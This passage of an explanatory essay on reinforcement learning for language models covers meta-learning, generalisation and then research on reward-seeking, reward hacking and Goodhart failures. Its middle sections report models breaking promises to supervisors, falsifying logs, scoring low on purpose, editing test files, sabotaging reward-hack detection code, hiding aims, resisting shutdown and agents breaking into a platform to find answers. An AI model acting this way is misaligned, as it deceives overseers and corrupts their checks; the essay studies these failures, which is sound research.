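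Storage is another limit. According to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Meta's Llama 3 70B needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token of input, about 35 million times what the model can store in its parameters per token of pre-training. At this rate, a million tokens, which Amodei compares to days or weeks of human reading, would fill 320 gigabytes. He regards longer inputs as an engineering problem, and newer designs do use less memory. But solving that problem would not answer the argument Sutton and Javed made to Sequoia Capital, that an agent can never stop learning. If they are right, developers will have to keep incurring $C$ indefinitely.

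### A learned procedure for learning

Training a model once for use in many sessions is useful only if the model retains something that helps in unfamiliar ones. Meta-reinforcement learning is one way this could happen. The model's weights change slowly during training until it has a procedure for learning quickly without further changes to them.

Two groups introduced the modern form in November 2016, Yan Duan and colleagues in *RL²* and Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. Both trained recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, on whole families of tasks. One family was the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown odds. At each step, the network's input included its previous action and the resulting reward, so that training pursued

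$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)} \left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t \right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid a_1, r_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$$

The algorithm draws a new task $M$ from the family $p(M)$, and the network takes $T$ actions in it. Each action $a_t$ can depend on everything that has happened in that task so far.

The basic argument for variety in training is that it favours general strategies over fixed responses. Suppose there are two machines, one that always pays 1 and one that never pays, and a coin toss decides which is which in each new task. The network gets ten pulls. If it always plays the left machine, it earns 5 on average. If it tries one machine and switches after a failure, it earns 10 half the time and 9 the other half, or 9.5 on average. Training therefore favours trying and switching. If the left machine had paid in every training task, always playing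 left would have earned 10, and training would not have favoured the more general strategy.

The researchers froze the networks' parameters after training and gave them new bandit problems. The networks did about as well as algorithms that mathematicians had designed for these problems. With their parameters frozen, they were using only their memory to learn which machine to play.

A language model can use the text of the session as its memory. An agent runs a test, reads the error message and revises its code, and the final reward reinforces habits that make good use of such feedback. Pachocki described OpenAI's purpose similarly, saying that because models can learn within the input, "we really need to teach them with RL to learn in context more efficiently".

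The 2016 experiments support a limited version of this claim, since the new bandits came from the same family as the training ones, and learning to explore slot machines does not teach a network to explore a legal dispute. The training tasks must also reward learning during the task. A mathematics problem that a model can solve straight from the prompt gives it little practice in using feedback. In 2020, GPT-3 could already learn tasks in context from a few examples after pre-training alone, so better pre-training may explain part of a later model's improvement.

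### What pre-training leaves to be learned

Dubois says he once thought reinforcement learning was too unreliable to use on language models. In his account, it began to work once models had already learned a great deal about the world. Developers can now make a model excellent at C++ with very little further training specific to C++, because its pre-training included so much C++ code.

A short calculation shows why a few bits might then be enough. If a model already behaves as desired with probability $p$, then singling out that behaviour takes

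$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

bits. Suppose a base model checks its work in 1% of responses. Selecting that habit takes about 6.6 bits, and if the same habit helps with every subject, the model does not have to learn it afresh for each one. Even for behaviour that appears once in a million responses, the figure is only 20 bits.

Such rare behaviour is hard to find, since the model would need a million attempts on average to produce one example. In Clay and colleagues' film-quotation test, the model that learned the line began only about 5 bits short of certainty, or roughly a 1 in 32 chance of producing it, while the model that had never produced it learned nothing. The argument from prior knowledge therefore works well for habits and facts that a base model already displays occasionally, but it does not explain how reinforcement learning could supply knowledge missing from pre-training, such as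 the customs of one workplace.

### The comparison with early pre-training

Amodei thinks reinforcement learning generalises as pre-training does, and he called the distinction a "red herring". He had watched the change from GPT-1 to GPT-2 at OpenAI. GPT-1 learned from unpublished novels, and getting better at predicting them did not help it much with other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. He saw it continue a list of house sizes and prices by following the pattern, a crude form of linear regression that nobody had taught it. He thinks reinforcement learning is broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to programming and then to many other tasks.

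This history shows that a method can look narrow because its data are narrow. It does not isolate the effect of broader data, because GPT-2 also had more than ten times as many parameters as GPT-1. OpenAI also only had to collect web text that millions of people had already written, whereas somebody must build each reinforcement learning environment. The million environments in Lambert's estimate could still be a narrow set if most of them concern software.

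Developers may also produce a broadly capable model without skills spreading from one field to another. Lambert describes a method in which developers train a separate specialist model for each field, then train one final model to match the specialists on responses that the final model generates. He lists DeepSeek V4 and the latest GPT models among those trained this way. Dubois likewise says that OpenAI chooses which fields to work on and that his team merges the results. A model made this way can do well in many fields even if training in one never helped with another, so its breadth alone is weak evidence for Amodei's view.

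### Replies to the information calculation

Ord granted that the bits in his calculation are not all equally useful, and Patel has since used this to argue for training by reward. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he suggests that reinforcement learning changes only what affects the outcome, and so leaves the rest of the model's knowledge unchanged. Imitating a full record of a day's work would also teach the model a lot of irrelevant wording.

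Patel's point shows that training on few bits of information doesn't necessarily have small effects. But the effects can just as well be harmful, as they were with Clay and colleagues' random rewards. How useful each bit is depends on how well the grader judges.

Another reply is that when a model solves a hard problem only after a long search or many attempts, developers can keep the successful solution and train the next model to reproduce it token by token. DeepSeek did this with R1, using an earlier model's reasoning to start the main run and later fine-tuning on selected solutions. The self-distillation that Patel favours is similar. The teacher is a copy of the model with the long session still in its input. The student lacks that input and trains to match the teacher's probabilities at every token, which gives it far more guidance than a single verdict would.

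The verdict on a solution still contains at most one bit, and the remaining tokens come from a model. But Ord's count leaves out that computation can turn information a model already has into skill it can use at once. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of a game and learned from who won. Before each move it searched through hundreds of possible continuations, and its network then learned to predict the result without searching. It became superhuman at Go, chess and shogi this way.

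However, AlphaZero needed a separately trained network for each of those games. Its success shows that a sparse reward can produce great skill, which refutes the claim that reinforcement learning must provide too little information to achieve much. It is still consistent with Ord's hypothesis that the skill will be deep and narrow. Distillation has a similar limit, because a student model that copies its teacher faithfully will also copy the teacher's mistakes.

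### Evidence that would decide the matter

If Amodei is right, each new field should need less training than the one before. Models should also improve in fields that developers left out of training, and learn faster within a session when they meet something unfamiliar, as the games of the ARC-AGI-3 test require. He gave a 90% chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He also said he could be wrong, because models might master everything that a program can check, and apply much of it to other work, but never fully learn to plan a Mars mission or write a novel.

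Success on longer tasks doesn't necessarily show that a model has learned to manage long projects, because it can also come from making fewer mistakes on each step. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. Practice on short tasks could be enough to produce this improvement. In Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* (2025), Lambert suspected that this was happening with OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that writes reports from web sources. He argued that training was making the individual steps more reliable, while prompting and longer running times combined them.

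If models keep needing new environments, that would count against the view. Zhang and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*, argue that laboratories keep adding environments largely because models are still poor at combining familiar skills to solve new problems. Unless that changes, they write, every new field will require its own investment in training data. They think part of the solution is the harness, the software around a model that divides a problem into calls to the model, because it can make each call resemble something the model has seen in training.

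A cleaner test would hold the base model and the amount of reinforcement learning fixed, vary only the number of different kinds of task, and measure performance on a kind left out of training. If performance stayed flat as variety increased, Amodei's comparison with GPT-2 would fail. If it rose, researchers would still have to find out which learned habit caused the improvement. Variety removes tricks that work in only one environment, but working out what the grader checks is useful in all of them, because every environment has a grader.

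## The view that models learn to pursue the score, and the experiments behind it

A model could generalise well to new tasks and still pursue the wrong goal in them. Some researchers expect reinforcement learning in many environments to produce such a model, one that pursues a high score from its grader in all of them.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still cleared the obstacles but ran to the right-hand end, often going straight past the coin. They called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal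 its trainers did not intend.

The reward in this experiment was correctly specified, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But in the training levels, an agent that aimed for the coin and one that simply headed right would have made much the same moves and earned the same reward, so training could not favour the intended aim.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same ambiguity exists in language models. The paper is a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception. Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts dates, and the grader runs good tests on it. A model that aims to serve the user and a model that aims to pass the tests both write a correct function. They behave differently only when the grader is mistaken or absent.

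The agent ran past the coin less often when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in some of the training levels, because heading right was no longer rewarded every time. This remedy doesn't work for a model that pursues the grader's approval. Developers can add tasks on which the user's wishes and the grader's approval differ, but the grader still assigns the reward, so a model that correctly predicts what the grader will approve never loses reward by pursuing that approval.

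### How training makes a trait more common

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), an Apollo Research paper by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a framework called trait selection decomposition. It measures training pressures to explain why a trait, such as checking an answer or reasoning about hidden tests, becomes more or less common. The team wants to replace qualitative arguments with numbers that researchers can compare, and tested the framework on several training pipelines and models.

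A simplified version of the reinforcement learning update shows how one such pressure works. Suppose each update changes the log-probability of a response in proportion to how far its reward is above or below average. If a share $q$ of responses has the trait, that share changes by about

$$\Delta q \approx \eta \, q(1-q)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the bracket is the average reward of responses with the trait minus that of responses without it. Suppose a model reasons about hidden tests in 20% of its attempts, and those attempts earn 0.7 on average while the rest earn 0.5. With $\eta = 1$, one update adds $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.032$, so the share rises from 20% to 23.2%. If the trait starts in only 0.1% of attempts, the same difference in reward adds 0.02 percentage points, and if the trait never appears, it cannot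 spread.

The formula has no term for whether the trait caused the higher reward, so a habit can spread just because it tends to accompany success. If two traits earn the same reward, the formula gives neither an advantage, as happened with the two possible aims in CoinRun.

Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. A toy calculation shows how this could happen. In this example, a model usually makes an ordinary attempt at a task. In 1% of attempts it uses a trick that earns 0.1 more but works only in that environment. In 0.1% of attempts it works out what the grader checks, which earns 0.05 more and works everywhere. Each batch of training multiplies a strategy's odds against an ordinary attempt by $e^{0.1}$ or $e^{0.05}$, and there are 200 batches in total.

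| | One environment | Ten environments, each with its own trick |
|---|---|---|
| Batches that reinforce a given trick | 200 | 20 |
| Batches that reinforce working out the grader | 200 | 200 |
| Final share of attempts using the local trick | almost 100% | 0.3% |
| Final share working out the grader | under 0.001% | 95% |

With one environment, the trick comes to dominate because it starts out more common and gets more reward than working out what the grader rewards. With ten environments, each trick gets only a tenth of the practice, while working out what the grader rewards benefits from training in all ten. *Physics of RL* draws a similar conclusion from another toy model, in which the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more diverse training has to be for it to dominate.

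The calculation assumes that practice with one grader helps equally with every other. If graders have little in common, learning to satisfy each one is a separate local trick. A more basic problem is that trying to do what the user wants also works in every environment. Variety therefore favours both this aim and seeking the grader's approval over local tricks, but it gives no reason to expect a model to seek approval rather than do what the user wants.

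Grader errors can favour reward-seeking over the intended aim. Suppose the grader is wrong in 2% of tasks, so that a model pursuing the grader's approval earns 0.02 more on average than one serving the user. Over 200 batches, the odds of reward-seeking against the intended aim grow by a factor of $e^{4}$, or about 55. If they began at 1 to 100, they end at about 1 to 2. A low error rate can therefore matter a great deal in a long training run, at least if the model finds most of the errors.

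### Reward that never becomes a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner objected to the assumption that an agent trained with reward will come to want reward. The training update strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and those computations need not refer to reward. In a later essay, quoted in Betley's *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (2026), Turner gives the example of a system that has learned to grab trash whenever it detects some near the centre of its view. Such a system could earn high reward for years without representing reward. The CoinRun agent fits Turner's account well, because it learned to move to the right.

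This shows that reinforcement learning does not by itself produce reward-seeking. But a CoinRun agent is trained only on its game, whereas a language model has been trained on text about graders, unit tests and reinforcement learning before its first rollout. It already has the concepts it would need to reason about its reward, and training updates can strengthen that reasoning like any other.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is only one of several simple aims that would do equally well in training, and that it is "far from certain" that a model will acquire any of them. So selection arguments can explain why reward-seeking might emerge, but they can't establish that it has. Højmark and colleagues accept Turner's distinction and do not count a model as reward-seeking if it earns high reward without representing its grader.

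### Giving a model opposed beliefs

Models sometimes write about their graders while reasoning. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of metadata in the input indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. The researchers chose such transcripts for their clarity, and any transcript is limited evidence because a model can act on a belief without writing it down, and what it writes often does not match what it does.

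Researchers also can't rely on putting a grader's preference in the prompt and checking whether the model follows it. When the grader's preference conflicted with what users wanted, GPT-5.5 recognised the conflict as a test and wrote its code the way users wanted. It may have done so because it cared about users, or because it guessed that the people testing it would reward this.

The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training, using a technique called synthetic document fine-tuning. For each invented fact, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens. They included news articles, internal memos and academic papers, all written as if the fact were true. In one, a speaker at a company meeting says OpenAI's chief executive believes double quotation marks in code reflect the company's core values. The researchers then trained the model under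 test on these documents as they would on ordinary text. The documents described only what people or graders wanted and never showed an AI model acting on it, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

The researchers first instilled one preference at a time, which didn't work. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, adopted a coding style after reading that EU law required that style, reasoning that the leadership would want to comply with the law. Similarly, a model that learns of a grader's preference might assume that users share it.

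To rule this out, they set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers a feature $f$ and that a rival authority, such as users, prefers the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference in how often the two copies produce the feature:

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{rival wants not-}f) - R(\text{grader wants not-}f,\ \text{rival wants } f)$$

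If the first copy uses $f$ in 90% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap is zero for a model that ignores both authorities and for one that gives them equal weight.

The features were Python style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU regulation. The team tested four checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different stages of training, from one reinforcement learning run for o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Each checkpoint required 36 separately trained copies, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions.

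Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew against every rival between the earliest checkpoint and the latest. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so o3 had not just become more responsive to authority in general. The trend was clear on short Python problems but mixed on longer exercises and on programming tasks that involved a moral dilemma. The researchers do not know why, though they suspect that models may recall the invented facts less often in some settings.

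### A promise to the supervisor

Quotation marks are harmless, so the team repeated the experiment to test honesty instead. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and another learned the reverse. Each copy then received a programming task that it could not finish without a certain file-editing tool, and it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

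| What the model learned | Early checkpoint broke its promise | Late checkpoint broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that an honest refusal would fail the grader's unit tests, and concluded that it should promise not to use the tool and then use it anyway.

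The 87% is close to the rate at which the late checkpoint broke its promise before learning any invented facts, so it is not evidence that the documents increased promise-breaking. Learning that the grader rewards honesty, however, cut the rate to 9%, even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task done. So the late checkpoint could behave honestly, but whether it did depended heavily on what it believed would score well. The pattern recurred in a second test, in which the model could avoid a penalty by falsifying regulatory reports.

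### How far the measurement can be trusted

A measurement like this might find a preference for the grader in any model. To check, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please graders, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. But on the other three evaluations, it found a small preference for the grader in the copy trained to please users. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that copy, which is plausible because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

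A more independent check used models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had trained gpt-oss-120b and another open model, Kimi K2.5, by RLVR on programming tasks, and both had learned to pass by editing the test files. On the choice between two ways of building a list, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b began cheating more readily.

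The experiment measured whether these models, which had learned to tamper with tests, wrote loops in a style that a grader supposedly liked. The invented documents did not mention tampering. So it seems that training rewarded one particular cheat, and the models learned something broader about satisfying graders.

The evidence from o3 comes from one run of one model, mostly on short tasks, and we won't know how typical o3 is until more models are tested. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and found no such effect. That study was a course project, and Højmark and colleagues, who had needed many attempts to get the documents right, had warned that a null result on a new model might only mean that the model had not adopted the invented beliefs. Olmo may also have had too little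 reinforcement learning, or the wrong kind, to become reward-seeking.

### What safety training changes

The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so the experiment does not show how the released model would behave. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI compared those checkpoints with the released model in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They define "metagaming" as reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. Metagaming is broader than reward-seeking, because a model can reason about its grader and then ignore it.

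During the same run for o3, the share of responses to alignment tests in which the model mentioned that it might be facing such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run contained no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning does not explain the change, because metagaming also increased in settings where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. The effect of the later training, including safety training, varied greatly from test to test:

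| Test | Metagaming, end of capabilities run | Metagaming, released o3 | Misconduct, end of capabilities run | Misconduct, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring low to avoid restrictions | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

In another test, the model faced a software task it could not complete and could either admit this or falsely claim success. Metagaming fell only slightly in this test, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

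Safety training stopped the model from falsifying logs in the test, but it is less clear whether it changed why the model was honest. The model may have learned to value accurate records, or it may have learned that graders penalise false ones and stopped mentioning graders in its reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell which explanation is right. OpenAI also gave the original gpt-oss-120b safety training before release, and that model still favoured the grader by 33 points.

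Metagaming is rare in everyday use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations between its staff and its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in a sample of conversations with the public. But most ordinary conversations don't resemble a training environment, so a model could be reward-seeking in programming tasks and still seldom mention a grader elsewhere.

### From passing tests dishonestly to sabotage

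A model that learns to cheat its grader in training may then misbehave in other ways. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic investigated this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). They started with a pre-trained model and taught it some ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through synthetic documents or in the prompt. One cheat was to end the program early with a signal that normally means every test has passed. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic programming environments where the cheats worked.

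The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do worse on every test of broader misconduct, although the training had not rewarded this. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear well-behaved while hiding other aims. The spread of a narrow fault into general bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

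RLHF on ordinary chat prompts then made the model behave well in conversation, but the model still misbehaved when working as an agent. Learning to cheat largely stopped leading to other misbehaviour when the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting.

Mia Taylor and colleagues found a similar effect with much milder cheating in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025). They wrote over a thousand examples of short, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function, in which the response exploited the scoring method instead of doing the job well. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train four models, including GPT-4.1, to reproduce these responses. Afterwards the models cheated in new settings and preferred less knowledgeable graders. When they could write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave them high marks. GPT-4.1 also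 fantasised about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged a user to poison her husband and tried to avoid being shut down.

Pursuit of the score does not explain the advice about poison well, because no grader was looking for such an answer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, suggest that practising shortcuts teaches a model to treat its evaluator as separate from the task. That fits the preference for ignorant graders and perhaps the sabotage, since a model that gains from cheating also gains if nobody can detect it. But the dictatorship looks more like a change of character. In human writing, people who cheat often do other bad things, so training a model to cheat may strengthen everything it associates with that kind of person. The success of inoculation prompting supports this explanation, because giving a model permission to cheat changes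 what cheating implies about its character but leaves the reward the same.

Both experiments made cheating far more common than developers would want. MacDiarmid and colleagues taught the model the cheats in advance and chose environments that allowed them, while Taylor and colleagues used no reinforcement learning at all. In the o3 run, where successful reward hacking was very rare, Schoen and Nitishinskaya gave the model some of the tests from MacDiarmid's study and found no misaligned answers. Yet the gap in the grader's favour grew during that run. A model can evidently become more attentive to its grader without the general misconduct that Anthropic saw, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

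### Cheating by current models

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), they were looking for the answers to the evaluation.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, gives a broader picture. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, as Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports. Gray Swan has tested 20 models, including these:

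| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX's AI division | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These rates describe behaviour, not motives. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. Gray Swan counts this as cheating, but an agent could do the same through carelessness, without any thought of a grader. A low rate is also ambiguous, because a reward-seeking model that recognises a safety test has good reason to behave well in it. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops developers from training on them but does not stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

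*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges. The models passed 41.5% of their attempts, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they solved only 26.1% of attempts without it. Some searched the internet for published solutions, while others read the answers from the test system's files. Increasingly strict instructions against cheating reduced its frequency from 33.0% to 8.5%. But an instruction made cheating more common in four models, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test system.

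Still, differences as large as those in Gray Swan's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning inevitably leads to cheating. All the leading developers use the method heavily, yet their models' cheating rates range from under 1% to over 60%, and two models from Google DeepMind are nearly 55 points apart. The quality of the graders, the amount of safety training and the choice of environments could all contribute, but developers publish too little about them for outsiders to separate their effects. It is also unclear from the rates whether GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less because it cares more about the task or because its graders were better at catching cheating. Repeating the opposed-beliefs experiment on the released models would help to answer that question.

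## What happens when a flawed reward is optimised hard

A flawed reward can do damage whatever a model's motives are, because choosing responses by their scores favours those scored higher than they deserve.

### Choosing the best of a thousand

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 responses to a prompt, and the grader's score $U$ for each one is its true quality $V$ plus an error $X$:

$$U = V + X$$

Developers can optimise against a reward without changing the model's parameters by keeping the highest-scoring of n responses, which is called best-of-n sampling. Let $V$ and $X$ be independent and follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

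The two variances add up, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, which gives the winner an expected proxy score of $1.41 \times 3.24 \approx 4.6$. Its expected quality follows from

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

The fraction here is one half, so the winner's true quality is about 2.3 and the other 2.3 points are error. A perfect grader would have picked a response with a quality of 3.2. The errors average zero over all 1,000 responses, but the winner's error tends to be positive because overrated responses are more likely to win.

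Doubling the standard deviation of the error lowers the quality of the top-scoring response to about 1.4, which is still well above average. If the errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, choosing from more responses always improves the result, although the score increasingly overstates the improvement.

### When a few errors are enormous

That reassuring result depends on how rare very large errors are. A normal distribution has a light tail: a value above 3 turns up about once in 740 draws, and a value above 6 about once in a billion. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

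$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} \, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

Suppose the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, for any $x$ of at least 1. It then exceeds 10 in one response out of 100, and 100 in one out of 10,000. If true quality is still normal, the chosen response has roughly the following quality:

| Responses to choose from | Perfect grader | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
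|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

When errors are normally distributed, a very high score usually comes from good quality and a lucky error together, but when errors are heavy-tailed, it usually comes from one enormous error. A response overrated by 40 points will probably win whether its quality is 2 or −2, so the grader selects on error alone and the gain in quality disappears. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that score and quality are even negatively correlated among the top scores if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than quality's.

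The KL penalty is meant to prevent such failures, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that it cannot guarantee this when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. For any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. If true quality is light-tailed, such a policy may be no better than the reference model.

The proof relies on changing very few responses. In the example above, the reference model produces an error above 10,000 once in 100 million responses. Suppose a new policy does so once in 1,000 responses and otherwise behaves as before. Errors above 10,000 average 20,000, so the mean score rises by about 20. The KL divergence is only about

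$$0.001 \times \ln\frac{0.001}{0.00000001} \approx 0.01$$

True quality hardly changes, because 99.9% of responses stay the same. If the errors were instead normally distributed, a KL divergence of 0.01 could raise the mean score by at most 0.2.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit. Neither theorem establishes which policy training will find, and a policy that never samples the one-in-100-million response cannot learn to repeat it.

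To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave ordinary model-written text scores that were approximately normally distributed. They also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high scores. The best string was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by only about 0.02. This suggests that the errors in the reward are light-tailed, although no search can cover more than a tiny part of all possible text.

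### Kinds of Goodhart failure

Random error is only one reason a measure stops tracking its goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure, which often occur together.

Regressional failure occurs when selecting for a high score also selects for luck, as in the best-of-1,000 example. If a reward model's scores are noisy, the top-scoring chatbot answer will usually be good, but not as good as its score implies. A developer who knows the size of the noise can correct the overestimate by halving every score, but the same answer will still rank first.

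In extremal failure, optimisation pushes responses into a range where the earlier relationship between reward and quality no longer holds. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe a reward model trained on answers where the longer ones were always better. It keeps rewarding extra length after length stops helping. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation, and notes that extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply.

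Causal failure occurs when the score and the goal are correlated but raising the score does not advance the goal. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality. A policy can then raise its score by padding its answers without adding information.

Adversarial failure requires an agent that has its own aims and manipulates the measure, such as a coding agent that rewrites the tests instead of fixing the program. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for models that could. Kouremetis's audit of cybersecurity challenges showed that current models can manipulate the measure.

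### What a definition lets one prove

To prove anything about reward hacking, researchers need a more exact definition than the informal one.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions over a set of policies. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ under each. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

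$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls a proxy reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can improve the proxy while worsening the true reward. In one of its examples, a robot cleans a house whose owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the robot earns one point each for the attic and the bedroom, no plan with a higher score leaves the house dirtier overall. If it earns points only for the attic, it can raise its score by cleaning the attic instead of the other two rooms, which leaves one room clean rather than two.

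The robot in this example follows fixed plans, whereas language models choose at random among responses, which makes a safe proxy much harder to find. Suppose a good, a fair and a poor response have true rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and proxy rewards of 1, 0.4 and 0. The proxy ranks all three correctly. But a policy that always gives the fair response has a higher true reward than one that gives the good or the poor response with equal probability (0.6 against 0.5), and a lower proxy reward (0.4 against 0.5).

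Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Over all random policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Restricting the comparison to policies with nearly the best proxy reward does not help. For a finite set of policies, such as a shortlist of finished models, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, but developers still have to find it.

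This rules out an unconditional guarantee for any realistic reward model, but it doesn't mean that training will go wrong. The definition covers every pair of policies, including ones that training would never reach. It also covers a policy that behaves very well but gets a low score, which poses little danger.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) notes that developers usually choose a proxy by imagining ordinary behaviour. It therefore requires only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation $r$ over the behaviour of some starting policy. In its definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below that of the starting policy. For example, average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow when people drive normally. But in a simulation, autonomous cars trained to raise it blocked the motorway's slip roads, so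 traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars waiting to join hardly moved.

This definition makes it possible to prove a minimum improvement:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Each $\Delta$ is the gain in average reward over the starting policy, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how far behaviour has moved from the starting policy, and grows very quickly when the new policy favours behaviour that was rare under the starting one.

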